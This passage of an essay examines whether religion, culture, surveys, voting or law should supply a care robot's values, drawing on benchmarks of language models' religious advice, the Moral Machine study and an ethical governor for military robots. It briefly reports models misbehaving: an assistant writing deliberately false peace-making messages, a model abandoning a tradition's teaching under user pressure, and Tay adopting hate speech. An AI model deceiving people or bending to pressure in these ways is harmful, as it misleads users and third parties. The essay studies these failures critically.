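Robots programmed with either tradition would often act alike. They would find out how serious a missed dose is, listen to the patient's complaint, and fetch a nurse when the danger is real. They would differ most when a competent patient refuses an important drug because she finds it unbearable. The Talmudic rule favours the doctor unless the drug itself endangers the patient, whereas the Catholic one may favour the patient. Neither rule specifies how many reminders amount to nagging. Patients may also belong to a different religion or to none, so a hospital that chose one tradition for all its robots would apply it to people who had never accepted it.

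### Testing language models on religious advice

A robot that runs on a language model would have some religious knowledge, because developers train these models on huge amounts of text. *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) summarises two tests of such models. On IslamicLegalBench, which covers seven schools of Islamic jurisprudence, the best model was right 68% of the time and made things up 21% of the time. On IslamTrust, which measures agreement with principles that Sunni Muslims share, the best model scored 66.5%. These tests, like the two described below, use only text, so they don't measure whether a robot can tell a refusal from a mumble.

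Kadous and Olsen instead wanted to measure how a model's advice affects a believer who asks for it. They started from a hadith, a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words, which compares a good companion to a perfume seller and a bad one to a man working a bellows, who may burn your clothes. They used a 13th-century collection of hadiths to create 140 everyday dilemmas and put them to eight AI systems. After the first answer, the user pushed back, for example by saying "if you cared about me you'd help". Two other language models scored the replies from −1, for harmful company, to +1, for advice in the Prophet's manner.

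GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 after the pushback when it had no information about the user's faith, and 0.87 when it had a one-page guide to good companionship. Qwen3-235B improved by about as much, but it started at −0.48 and reached only 0.12.

The hadith about companions suits machines well because its standard for a companion is their effect, not their inner state. But the same collection opens with a chapter on intention, which includes a hadith that actions count according to their intentions, so a test based only on effect leaves the problem of right intention unsolved. The researchers also didn't measure effects on real users, but relied on judging models to infer them from the conversations.

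One dilemma shows how hard it is to apply a religious text correctly. A user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by falsely telling each that the other had said affectionate things about him. Ansari, an assistant built for Muslims, found a genuine teaching that permits a kind untruth to make peace, praised the plan and wrote the false messages. A general model with the one-page guide refused and suggested truthful messages instead. Kadous and Olsen consider Ansari's answer a misuse of the text, and it received the lowest score. But some Muslim scholars might side with Ansari, because a well-known hadith says that someone who makes peace by inventing good things to say is not a liar. Writing a benchmark therefore also requires interpreting the tradition.

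*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to eight traditions, including secular philosophy, with 555 dilemmas and five models. When users didn't mention their religion, the average score was 0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy, but −0.03 for Catholicism and Sunni Islam. One sentence identifying the user as a practising believer raised the Catholic and Sunni average to 0.40, and a one-page guide raised it to 0.71. So the models could often give advice that fitted a religion, but didn't unless someone told them the user's religion.

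The researchers read a sample of the failures and noticed that the models' answers tended to sound like those of a secular counsellor. The answers treated the user's choice as the highest good, presented binding rules as options, and offered relief from guilt even where the religion teaches that guilt is a call to make amends. If this is right, a care robot built on such a model would probably put great weight on a patient's autonomy even if no one had programmed it to. Its makers would have chosen a particular moral outlook by default, though they might think they had left religion and morality out.

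Even a robot that has the right information may abandon a religion's teaching under pressure from a user. In one dilemma, a practising Catholic had to make medical decisions for a dying father, and the rest of the family favoured an assisted death. GPT-5.6 Terra explained that the Church couldn't approve of this, and recommended good palliative care and a priest. When the user asked it to set the faith aside, it answered that in secular ethics the father's own choice would carry "very great weight" if he was competent and nobody was pressing him. Its score on the benchmark, which measures faithfulness to a tradition, fell from +1 to −1. But a faithful answer isn't always good advice, and many people would think it right to give a secular answer to a user who had explicitly asked for one.

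Disagreement within a religion creates another difficulty. The researchers wrote 50 ordinary pastoral questions and answered each from the texts of seven Protestant traditions, such as the Lutheran and the Baptist. The practical advice was the same for 78% of the questions and differed in substance for 16%, including on oaths and the use of force. The benchmark includes only questions on which the traditions agree, but a robot in a Protestant home would also have to handle those on which they disagree.

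Hinduism may be harder still to reduce to one guide. Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, interviewed 15 Hindus in Bangladesh about their use of AI. One woman who had never studied the scriptures found AI a useful way to approach them when she was stressed at work. But participants complained that AI flattened the differences between regions and schools of thought, and that it imitated divine authority. Das and colleagues recommend that such systems disclose their limits and present more than one interpretation. That is good advice for a chatbot, but a robot holding a pill has to choose a single action.

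These benchmarks have serious limits. Language models did all the scoring, and one of the two judges in FaithfulBench was also one of the models tested. The dilemmas were in English, and experts in the relevant tradition audited only three of the eight sets. The scores are reasonable evidence that a short written guide changes models' answers, but weaker evidence that believers would approve of the changed answers.

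### What the Vatican says

The Catholic Church has set out its official position in two recent documents. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, argues that a machine cannot be a moral agent because only humans act freely, accept the consequences and have a conscience. The note quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, whereas people can decide in their hearts. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who design, run and use the machine.

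Some of the Vatican's reasoning needs adjusting for robots, because the note describes AI as "lacking a physical body" and a care robot has one. But its main point, which is close to the objection that a robot has no childhood, is that people become wise through experiences such as illness and reconciliation. Giving a machine arms and cameras doesn't give it those experiences.

Religious values could still guide a robot. According to the note, technology reflects the outlook of its makers and owners, who should judge each use by whether it respects human dignity. A Catholic engineer could agree with the whole note and still program a robot to respect a patient's refusal.

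The second document, the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), is a formal letter on Church teaching. Leo XIV agrees that AI has no conscience or empathy, and calls for clear responsibility at every stage of its development. He also warns that "a more moral AI" isn't enough if its morality "is determined by a few".

This warning applies to any attempt to give robots religious values. AI companies have begun to consult religious leaders. Conwill and colleagues report that Anthropic has met Protestant leaders, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI joined a round table with Hindu, Sikh, Baha'i, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint leaders. These meetings bring in more people, but the companies still decide whose advice to follow. The Catholic Church has a similar problem, since a small number of men settle its doctrine. Catholics accept these men's authority by belonging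 to the Church, but a Muslim patient in a Catholic hospital has not accepted it.

### Could a robot practise a religion?

Some writers think robots could do more than follow religious rules. McBride (2015), in *The Advent of Postmodern Robotic Technoreligiosity*, predicted that parents would want robot nannies to teach their children the family's religion, so companies would sell Muslim, Jewish and Christian models and pay clergy to check the software. A teacher in Iran had already modified a small humanoid robot in 2014 to show children how to pray. McBride argued that no single feature, such as belief in a god, is essential to religion. On this minimal definition, a robot that lives by a religious code counts as religious.

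McBride considered the practical consequences of this idea. If a robot can reason about right and wrong, it can choose wrongly, so it can sin. But it wouldn't inherit original sin as Augustine understood it, because it wasn't conceived through sex. A church could baptise a robot by sprinkling, but full immersion might ruin it. He also considered a stricter definition of religion, which requires an experience of the holy, and speculated that scientists might one day copy such an experience from a human brain into a robot's.

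Some Buddhists are open to similar ideas. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that a robot could attain enlightenment, and a temple in Kyoto has a robot called Mindar that preaches as Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. In words written for it, Mindar has claimed to be closer to Buddhahood than people are because it has no attachments, but a machine that never had desires hasn't overcome them.

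McBride's minimal definition is too generous. A prayer book also contains a religious code, but nobody thinks the book itself is religious. He replies that people will find it more natural to call a humanoid robot religious, since it can talk, learn and reason. People may call it religious, but that doesn't show that the robot has a faith.

Jewish law offers a more exact way to distinguish following a religion's rules from practising the religion. Jews must hear a ram's horn blown at the New Year, and under the Mishnah, someone who has no duty to perform this act can't fulfil it for others. Even if a robot blew the horn perfectly, its listeners would not have fulfilled their duty unless the robot had religious duties of its own. The rule about feeding the sick on Yom Kippur has no such requirement because its purpose is to keep the patient alive, so a robot can bring her food.

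## Whose culture should a robot's values come from?

A culture's customs and expectations could be a fairer source of values for a robot than any one faith, because everyone grows up in a culture, including people with no religion. Cultures also disagree, though, and few have an authority that can settle what they teach. How much this matters depends partly on how much people around the world differ.

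### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to find out concerned self-driving cars, which are robots because they sense, decide and move. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that showed visitors a car in an unavoidable accident. The car could stay on course or swerve, and somebody would die either way. Visitors saw 13 of these dilemmas in a session and clicked on the outcome they preferred in each. The characters differed in number, species, age, sex, fitness and social status. The website also varied whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whom the car would hit if it stayed on course.

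The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each feature, they compared how often people spared characters with it and characters without it, averaging over everything else. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for the young than for the old, so people chose the young about three times in four. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives over fewer. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion. None of these traits reversed any preference.

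Countries varied more noticeably. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and used a program to group those with similar answers. It produced three clusters:

- A Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern one included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. It had a weaker preference for saving the young and people of high status.
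- A Southern one contained Latin America, France and some places with French influence. It favoured women and fit people more strongly than the others did, and humans over pets less strongly.

People in countries with greater economic inequality also favoured high-status characters more.

These clusters are easy to overinterpret. They differ mostly in how strongly people hold a preference, and seldom in which side people favour. The researchers also put all nine preferences on a common scale before grouping the countries, so a small difference on one could count as much as a large difference on another. One cluster contains both Japan and Saudi Arabia, so it hardly represents a single culture whose values could be programmed into a robot.

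The sample is another problem, because visitors chose to take part and needed internet access. Adding millions of volunteers of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their data aren't definitive evidence of what societies prefer. But they find it reassuring that the more a country differed culturally from the United States on the World Values Survey, the more its residents' answers tended to differ from Americans' answers.

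The dilemmas were also unrealistic. Visitors knew for certain who everyone was and who would die, but a real car can't know whether someone is an executive or homeless. More seriously, visitors had to choose a side. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, gave similar choices to 2,352 people in the US and the UK, but let about half of them answer that the car should treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. In a second study, the researchers replaced this option with one that openly mentioned killing, and 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex.

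The Moral Machine team replied that visitors could show that they wanted equal treatment by setting a slider to its midpoint after the dilemmas. But the slider page was optional, and the original article didn't analyse those answers. Its results on sex and status are therefore better evidence of which way people lean when forced to choose than of how they want cars to behave.

Equal treatment doesn't settle what the car should do, either. Suppose a woman is in its path, and it can save her only by swerving into a man. The car could choose at random or always stay on course, and both policies ignore sex. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, tested such rules and found that people mainly wanted impartiality, and that staying on course was the most attractive way to achieve it. Similarly, a care robot that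 ignores residents' age and status still needs some way to decide who gets the television remote.

### Morals that many societies share

Anthropologists' records suggest more agreement. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used written accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent the world's regions, to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property.

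The researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 cases where one of the seven behaviours was presented as morally good or bad. It was good in all but one. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open stealing because it showed that the thief wasn't intimidated by anyone. Respect for property appeared as a moral value in 54 of the 60 societies, but fair division appeared in only nine, perhaps because the researchers defined fair division strictly.

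The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and writers rarely use such phrases as criticism. Two of the three coders also wrote the study. Still, the researchers looked for societies that condemned any of these behaviours and found none, which is good evidence against the claim that moral values differ without limit.

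In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality covers more than cooperation. People everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, and he suspects that punching a stranger would cause trouble in any community. A robot with only the seven values might be loyal and brave but have no general rule against hitting people.

For a robot, the larger gap is that the study couldn't measure how societies rank these values. Curry and colleagues had the impression that the rankings varied, with some societies putting family before group and others the reverse. A robot often needs this ranking. For example, if a resident's nephew asks it to bring him another resident's slippers because his aunt's feet are cold, helping family conflicts with respecting property.

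### What people want from robots

General moral values may not predict what people want from a machine. Nomura's *General Republics’ Opinions on Robot Ethics* reports a 2013 survey of 100 people each in Japan, the United States, Germany and France. They answered three open questions about what "robots" and "ethics" brought to mind, what problems robots might cause, and how to solve those problems.

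In France, 36 people mentioned unemployment, compared with 13 in Japan. Crime and war came up 15 times in Japan and 16 in the United States, but three times in each of the two European countries. In Japan, 52 people wanted to restrict what robots can do or where people use them, compared with 30 in France. This doesn't fit the popular belief that the Japanese are especially relaxed about robots. However, the samples were small, the survey is old, and people may have understood the word "ethics" differently in each language.

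A larger survey for the European Commission in 2012 found that 60% of people in the EU wanted to ban robots from caring for children, the elderly and the disabled. Some people may therefore object to a care robot whatever values it has.

People within a country also differ. Almost half of Nomura's Japanese respondents didn't suggest restrictions, and almost a third of the French ones did. Engineers who used nationality to predict what a patient wants would often be wrong.

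### A care robot that adapts to culture

The CARESSES project, funded by the European Union and Japan, tried to avoid this mistake. Its engineers gave a humanoid robot called Pepper information about cultural groups, such as how their members usually greet each other and what they like to talk about. The robot used this information only as a starting point, then asked each person about their preferences and adjusted its behaviour to the answers.

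Irena Papadopoulos and her colleagues tested the robot in care homes in England and Japan and published the results in 2022. They randomly assigned residents to a Pepper with the full cultural system, a Pepper with a more limited version, or usual care without a robot. Residents with a robot had it for up to 18 hours over two weeks. Thirty-three people completed the trial. Emotional wellbeing improved compared with usual care in the group with the full system (p = 0.019) and in the two robot groups combined (p = 0.031). Loneliness didn't change significantly.

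The trial gives some evidence that a visit from a robot can cheer people up, but both of these comparisons were with no robot, so they can't show that the cultural knowledge helped. Residents might have enjoyed any talkative visitor. With 33 people in three groups, the trial could have detected only a large difference between the two versions of the robot.

The project also dealt mostly with manners and conversation. A robot should learn that a resident prefers a bow to a handshake, but a mistake about that does little harm, while a wrong guess about who should make her medical decisions could do a lot.

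### Which cultures do language models reproduce?

A robot that runs on a language model has a cultural bias before anyone adapts it. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues compared several GPT models' answers to survey questions with those of people around the world. The models' answers were closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models which country to represent, the models' answers moved closer to those of its people for 71–81% of countries.

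Later research suggests that the habits also depend on the language of the conversation. Jackson Lu, Lesley Song and Lu Zhang reported in 2025 that GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE emphasised relationships more in Chinese and individual independence more in English. The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues gave 19 models dilemmas based on the Moral Machine in more than 100 languages, and found that the models matched human preferences considerably better in some languages than in others. A care robot might therefore treat a patient's refusal differently depending on whether she speaks Chinese or English, even though her values are the same in both.

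In the 2026 FaithfulBench tests, models showed a similar default in religious advice, tending to sound like secular counsellors until someone told them the user's faith. But it may be wrong to say that a model "has" a culture. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2025 that models' apparent values could shift when researchers changed only the format of the questions, and that instructions to represent a culture had erratic effects. The models in these studies have mostly been replaced, so a hospital would have to test the model it planned to use, in its patients' languages and with differently worded questions.

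### Four ways to choose

One policy would give every robot the same universal values. This works best for prohibitions that nearly everyone accepts, such as the ban on hitting patients. It is less useful when a patient refuses a dose, because the seven values that Curry and his colleagues studied include respect for superiors and help for family, but not a patient's autonomy.

A longer list could include autonomy, but someone has to choose what goes on it. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 papers on robots in healthcare, education and homes, and used them to draw up such a list with the help of ethics experts. Everyone who wrote those papers worked in North America or Western Europe, perhaps partly because the review covered only publications in English. A list that starts from those papers can't be assumed to represent the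 values of the whole world.

Another policy is to follow the majority wherever the robot works, so a robot in Osaka could behave differently from one in Lyon. But Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) point out in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* that imposing a majority's values on a group with a distinct culture can be wrong, and most large hospitals treat patients from many groups. The majority may also be unjust. If a robot in a very unequal country copied the preference for high-status people, it might answer rich residents' call buttons first.

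Adapting robots to each place would also be a lot of work. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that tailoring a self-driving car to one locality would take a nationwide consultation and nearly 200 ranked rules.

A robot could instead adopt its user's values. Ramanayake and Nallur simulated a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. Its adjustable settings control how much weight it gives to the resident's autonomy and wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts. It can break one of its standard rules if doing so fits these settings and agrees with past cases. One experienced care worker supplied the judgments on those cases, so the robot's standard of acceptable behaviour came partly from that worker, whatever settings the resident chose.

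Following the user's values makes sense when the consequences fall mostly on the user, but it works badly when they fall on someone else. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier research that asked nearly 2,000 people about self-driving cars. Respondents thought a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, but they would rather buy one that protected its occupants. If manufacturers let customers choose, pedestrians would be at greater risk. It also isn't always obvious who the user is. A care robot's user could be the patient who receives the pills, the nurse who gives the robot instructions, or the hospital that bought it.

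### What if people vote?

A vote gives everyone affected a say. In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used Moral Machine answers to model the preferences of 1.3 million people. The models could simulate a vote on a new dilemma faster than a real electorate could hold one. But a vote can fail to produce a winner, even when there are few voters and all of them vote honestly.

Suppose three care-home residents vote on what the robot should do when someone refuses a mild painkiller. Ruth cares most about being left alone. Omar thinks people often change their minds when reminded. Mei trusts the nurse, but if there is no nurse, she prefers silence to nagging.

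| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Accept the refusal | Remind again | Call a nurse |
| Omar | Remind again | Call a nurse | Accept the refusal |
| Mei | Call a nurse | Accept the refusal | Remind again |

Ruth and Mei would rather the robot accept the refusal than remind again. Ruth and Omar would rather it remind again than call a nurse. But Omar and Mei would rather it call a nurse than accept the refusal. Although each resident's own ranking is consistent, the majority preferences form a circle, with each option losing to another by two votes to one.

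The manager could hold two rounds of voting, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first round is between accepting and reminding, accepting wins and then loses to calling a nurse. If the first round is between reminding and calling a nurse, reminding wins and then loses to accepting. The manager can therefore decide what the robot does by choosing the order of the votes.

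No voting method can remove every difficulty of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three modest conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. Second, the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Third, no single person's ranking may always decide the result.

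Voting is still an option, because cycles seem to be fairly rare in real elections and a tie-breaking rule announced in advance would stop the manager from manipulating the result. A more basic objection is that some decisions shouldn't be up to the group. The residents can reasonably vote on how loudly the robot speaks in the lounge, but Omar and Mei have no right to outvote Ruth about her own painkiller.

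The policies therefore suit different decisions. A hospital could apply the same prohibitions on harming people everywhere, let patients decide matters that mostly affect themselves, and hold votes about shared spaces. The robot could use local custom as its first guess about manners, as in CARESSES. People would still disagree about which decisions belong in which group, especially where families expect a say in a patient's treatment.

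### Does approval make something right?

All the surveys above record what people approve of, but something isn't right just because most people approve of it. Free people in many societies once accepted slavery, and an accurate survey of their opinions would not have justified it. To infer what is right from a survey, an engineer needs another premise, such as "whatever most people here approve of is right here".

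Some moral relativists think that right and wrong exist only relative to a group's norms, so a robot could learn what is right in a group from a careful record of its norms. One objection is that this makes every reformer wrong by definition, including the first people in a slave-owning society to oppose slavery. Relativists can answer that a society's norms include its underlying principles, not just its current opinions. Abolitionists often appealed to religious or political principles that slave owners also claimed to hold, so they could be right by their own society's standards. This answer is reasonable, but it means that a robot can't simply copy survey results.

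Relativists also don't have to accept every moral code. The philosopher David Wong argues that a morality has to make cooperation possible, and that several codes can do this but others can't. Curry and colleagues mention his work as an example of a middle way between absolutism and relativism.

Universalists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever a society thinks of them. They point out that disagreement alone doesn't disprove this, since people once disagreed about the shape of the Earth. Relativists reply that observation settled that question, but nothing similar can settle whether a fourth reminder is disrespectful. Universalists answer that arguments can still expose mistakes, such as demanding a freedom for oneself while denying it to others. They can also explain much cultural variation, because the same duty of respect may require a bow in one place and a handshake in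 another.

Finding that everyone agrees wouldn't settle the dispute. Curry and colleagues conclude that people everywhere share some morals, as Hume believed and Locke denied. But that conclusion is about what people value, not what they should value. If all 60 societies approved of obeying superiors, a universalist could still argue that they were all too obedient.

### Should robots learn from the public or from ethicists?

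Michael and Susan Anderson, who programmed the Nao robot to remind patients about medicine, firmly believe that universal moral standards exist. *Personal robots are coming into your home* (Graham, 2018) describes them as opposed both to academics who deny this and to those, such as the Moral Machine researchers, who would derive standards from popular consensus. In the Great Bend Tribune's version of the article, Susan Anderson argues that robots should learn from ethicists because ethicists have more experience and are better judges. She calls ordinary people's behaviour "a pretty bad record". She hopes to develop an ethical theory that all rational people could accept, and thinks people will agree more easily if they ask how they want robots to treat them.

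The article supports her with the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned hate speech from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted less than a day. But Tay learned from anyone who talked to it, including people trying to corrupt it, so its failure isn't evidence against a careful survey. The Moral Machine itself provides a better example. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, complained to Scientific American that the public's answers included unethical choices, such as saving dogs rather than criminals.

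The Moral Machine researchers are more cautious than the article suggests. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main authority on ethical policy. Their argument for considering those preferences is largely practical, since people wouldn't buy the cars if they hated the rules ethicists had agreed on. German guidelines, for example, prohibit cars from choosing victims by age, and the researchers expect a strong backlash the first time such a car sacrifices a child. But they also hope that a community will decide what it believes is right and that machines will "unerringly follow these moral preferences", which is close to the view the Andersons reject.

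The Andersons are right that popularity isn't enough, but ethicists disagree with each other too, and irrelevant factors can influence their judgments. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which they presented moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. Ethicists are probably better than most people at noticing when two principles conflict or an argument fails, but they have no special knowledge of how a particular patient wants a robot to speak to her, or whether she would be ashamed if it called a nurse. It would make sense to ask the public and the patients what matters to them, then ask ethicists to check the answers for inconsistencies and unfairness.

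### When the family shares the decision

In the refused-medicine case the Andersons describe, the patient makes her own decisions, but in many families relatives expect to share in them. In 1995, Leslie Blackhall and colleagues published a survey that asked 800 older people in Los Angeles, from four ethnic groups, who should decide about life support. Among European Americans, 65% said the patient, compared with 41% of Mexican Americans and 28% of Korean Americans, who more often said the family.

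Life support is much more serious than a daily pill, and opinions may have changed since 1995. But suppose a Korean American patient refuses her blood-pressure tablet and says, "Ask my son." A robot programmed only to respect her own choice might record a refusal and leave. She may have meant that she wants her son to decide, in which case leaving without asking him would go against her wishes.

The robot also can't assume that she wants her son involved just because she is Korean American. In the same survey, more than a quarter of Korean Americans thought the patient should decide. If the robot called such a patient's son without asking her, it would reveal her medical information and might start an argument she had hoped to avoid.

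Turning down the autonomy setting in Ramanayake and Nallur's robot would make the resident's wellbeing count for relatively more, but it wouldn't give her son a say. The designers would have to add him as someone the robot can consult and specify which decisions she has shared with him.

The simplest way to find out is for a nurse to ask the patient before the robot starts work, preferably when her relatives are out of the room. She might want her son to hear about every missed dose, only about dangerous ones, or about none. If she asks him to decide for her, the robot can pass on his advice and tell the nurse what he said. But her request wouldn't give him permission to have the tablet hidden in her jam, because she hasn't agreed to be deceived. If she tells the robot one morning to leave her son out of it, the robot shouldn't call him just because she agreed to calls last month.

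## Can law supply the values a robot acts on?

The same law applies to all of a hospital's patients, even if they don't share a religion or customs. Anyone can read the law, officials enforce it, and courts settle disputes about what it means. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes law an unusually legitimate source of rules for AI. In a democracy, people can vote out legislators who pass bad laws, and judges often have to give reasons for their decisions. By contrast, the companies that build language models mostly write the models' rules themselves, with little public input.

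People may never agree on whether an act was moral, but there is often a procedure for deciding whether it was lawful. Courts and lawyers can also draw on earlier decisions, which provide far more worked examples than any company's list of principles. However, Kolt and colleagues call obeying the law a "lower bound" and don't claim it is enough. Their argument about legitimacy also applies mainly to democracies.

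### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam, who proposed the "guilt" score for military robots, also tried to make such robots obey the laws of war. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a program called an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it works in six steps:

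1. The control software proposes an action, such as firing at a group of soldiers.
2. The governor turns sensor readings, target information and mission data into short logical statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It retrieves the constraints that currently apply. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders about using force. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement.
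4. It checks the prohibitions. If the action would violate even one, the governor blocks it and reports the reason to the planning software, which informs the human commander.
5. If nothing forbids the attack, the governor checks whether at least one obligation requires it. If none does, the robot holds its fire.
6. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. If it can't find a proportionate one, the robot doesn't fire.

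The researchers tested the governor in a simulation based loosely on a real event. A drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. Its control software was set to fire at every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack. One prohibition barred attacks on identified targets close to a cultural landmark, and the researchers had classed the cemetery as one. The governor blocked the attack and reported the reason.

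This shows that a computer can apply a legal prohibition once it has the facts, but the simulation supplied those facts. Arkin and colleagues assume that a robot can identify targets accurately, and they admit that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations. A real drone would have to distinguish soldiers from mourners. The governor's prohibition is also simpler than the law, because the 1954 Hague Convention on cultural property makes an exception for imperative military necessity. Here the simplification made the governor stricter than the law, but a simplified rule could also permit something that the law forbids.

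Proportionality is harder to program. The laws of war prohibit an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but they don't specify how many deaths would be excessive when the target is, for example, a bridge. Arkin's software needs numbers. In one test of the guilt score, the robot lost all its weapons when the score reached 100. Before scaling, each civilian death added one point. Deaths beyond what the target's importance justified added 50 more, and excessive damage to buildings added 25. A single casualty among friendly forces had infinite weight. The researchers called these weights arbitrary and didn't recommend them for real missions, but any working version would need weights that the Geneva Conventions don't provide.

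Arkin and colleagues believe the design would also suit healthcare. If a care robot's planner produced a plan to hide a tablet in a patient's jam, a governor could block the plan if someone had thought to prohibit secret medication.

### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Self-driving cars must obey many more rules than Arkin's drone. To write these rules exactly, engineers often use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) applies this logic to German rules on dual carriageways. It divides each rule into a condition and a requirement, adds the legal exceptions to the condition, and breaks both parts into facts a computer can check.

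For example, a German driver must not speed up while another vehicle is overtaking. The formal version is:

□((right(i, j) ∧ near(i, j)) ⇒ ¬acc(i))

The box means "always", ∧ means "and", ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The formula means that whenever car *i* is to the right of car *j* and near it, car *i* is not accelerating. It needs no term for overtaking because drivers may normally overtake only on the left.

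The researchers still had to define "near" and "accelerating". They chose three metres and 0.5 metres per second squared, although neither figure is in the regulation. Read literally, the formula also forbids a car in the right lane from pulling away with everyone else when a traffic jam clears if another car is beside it on the left, though human drivers would never read the rule that way.

Other rules needed similar choices. The regulation requires an overtaking car to travel at a "substantially higher" speed. A court had interpreted this as 10 km/h faster for trucks, so the researchers used the same figure for cars. Under the regulation, drivers must also move back to the right as soon as possible after overtaking. The researchers relaxed this to a ban on moving back before it is safe, so a car that stayed in the left lane forever would satisfy their version.

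Applying a law can require judgment even when physics supplies the formula. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks a language model's driving decisions, uses the German rule that drivers must be able to stop safely if the car in front suddenly brakes. The safe gap is the distance the following car travels during the reaction time, plus its braking distance, minus that of the car in front. If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, a one-second reaction time gives a gap of about 28 metres. If worn tyres, for example, limit the following car to 6 metres per second squared, the gap is about 44 metres. The law doesn't specify which braking rate to assume.

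Formalising a law can also reveal faults in it. Traffic on a German motorway has right of way over traffic that is joining it, but where a lane ends, drivers must let each other in alternately. Esterle and colleagues found that these two rules contradict each other because the regulation doesn't make one an exception to the other.

When the researchers applied their formulas to recordings of traffic, they found that German drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time and that roughly a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the car behind. These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions, including a one-second reaction time. Even so, a car that always obeyed the formulas would drive differently from the people around it.

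Engineers have also formalised rules for intersections and ships, according to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024). Formalisation works best where a law already deals with distances, speeds and positions.

### Fifty-two versions of one speed limit

A speed limit seems like the easiest law to program, because a computer only has to compare two numbers. In an experiment presented in 2013, Lisa Shay, a computer scientist at the US Military Academy at West Point, and three colleagues tested this by asking 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets.

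Computer science students at West Point wrote programs to issue speeding tickets, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They worked from a Toyota Prius's speed data and the speed limits on its route. One group had to apply the letter of the law, while others followed a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the data covered an hour-long commute and that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

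The programmers knew the Prius's speed and the speed limit, but they had to decide what counted as one offence. If a sensor takes a reading every second, ten minutes of speeding could be one offence or 600. They also had to decide whether to ignore small excesses. Police officers often do, and the Prius sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

The groups' different instructions probably caused part of the spread, and experienced traffic lawyers might have agreed more. But the experiment shows that programmers can make legal decisions that nobody authorized them to make. Afterwards, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads that their own programs policed. All but one said no, and Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the exception agreed only if she could add a secret exemption for herself.

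*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators write many laws expecting officials to enforce them leniently. A machine that enforces such a law every time makes it harsher than people thought it was. The paper therefore suggests that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should keep human discretion in another. The same concern applies in a hospital. A nurse probably wouldn't report a patient who took her tablet ten minutes late because she was on the phone. A robot that reported every late dose would turn the medication schedule into a form of surveillance.

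### No vehicles in the park

Most laws rely on words rather than numbers, and the words can be uncertain. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought general words have a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this "open texture".

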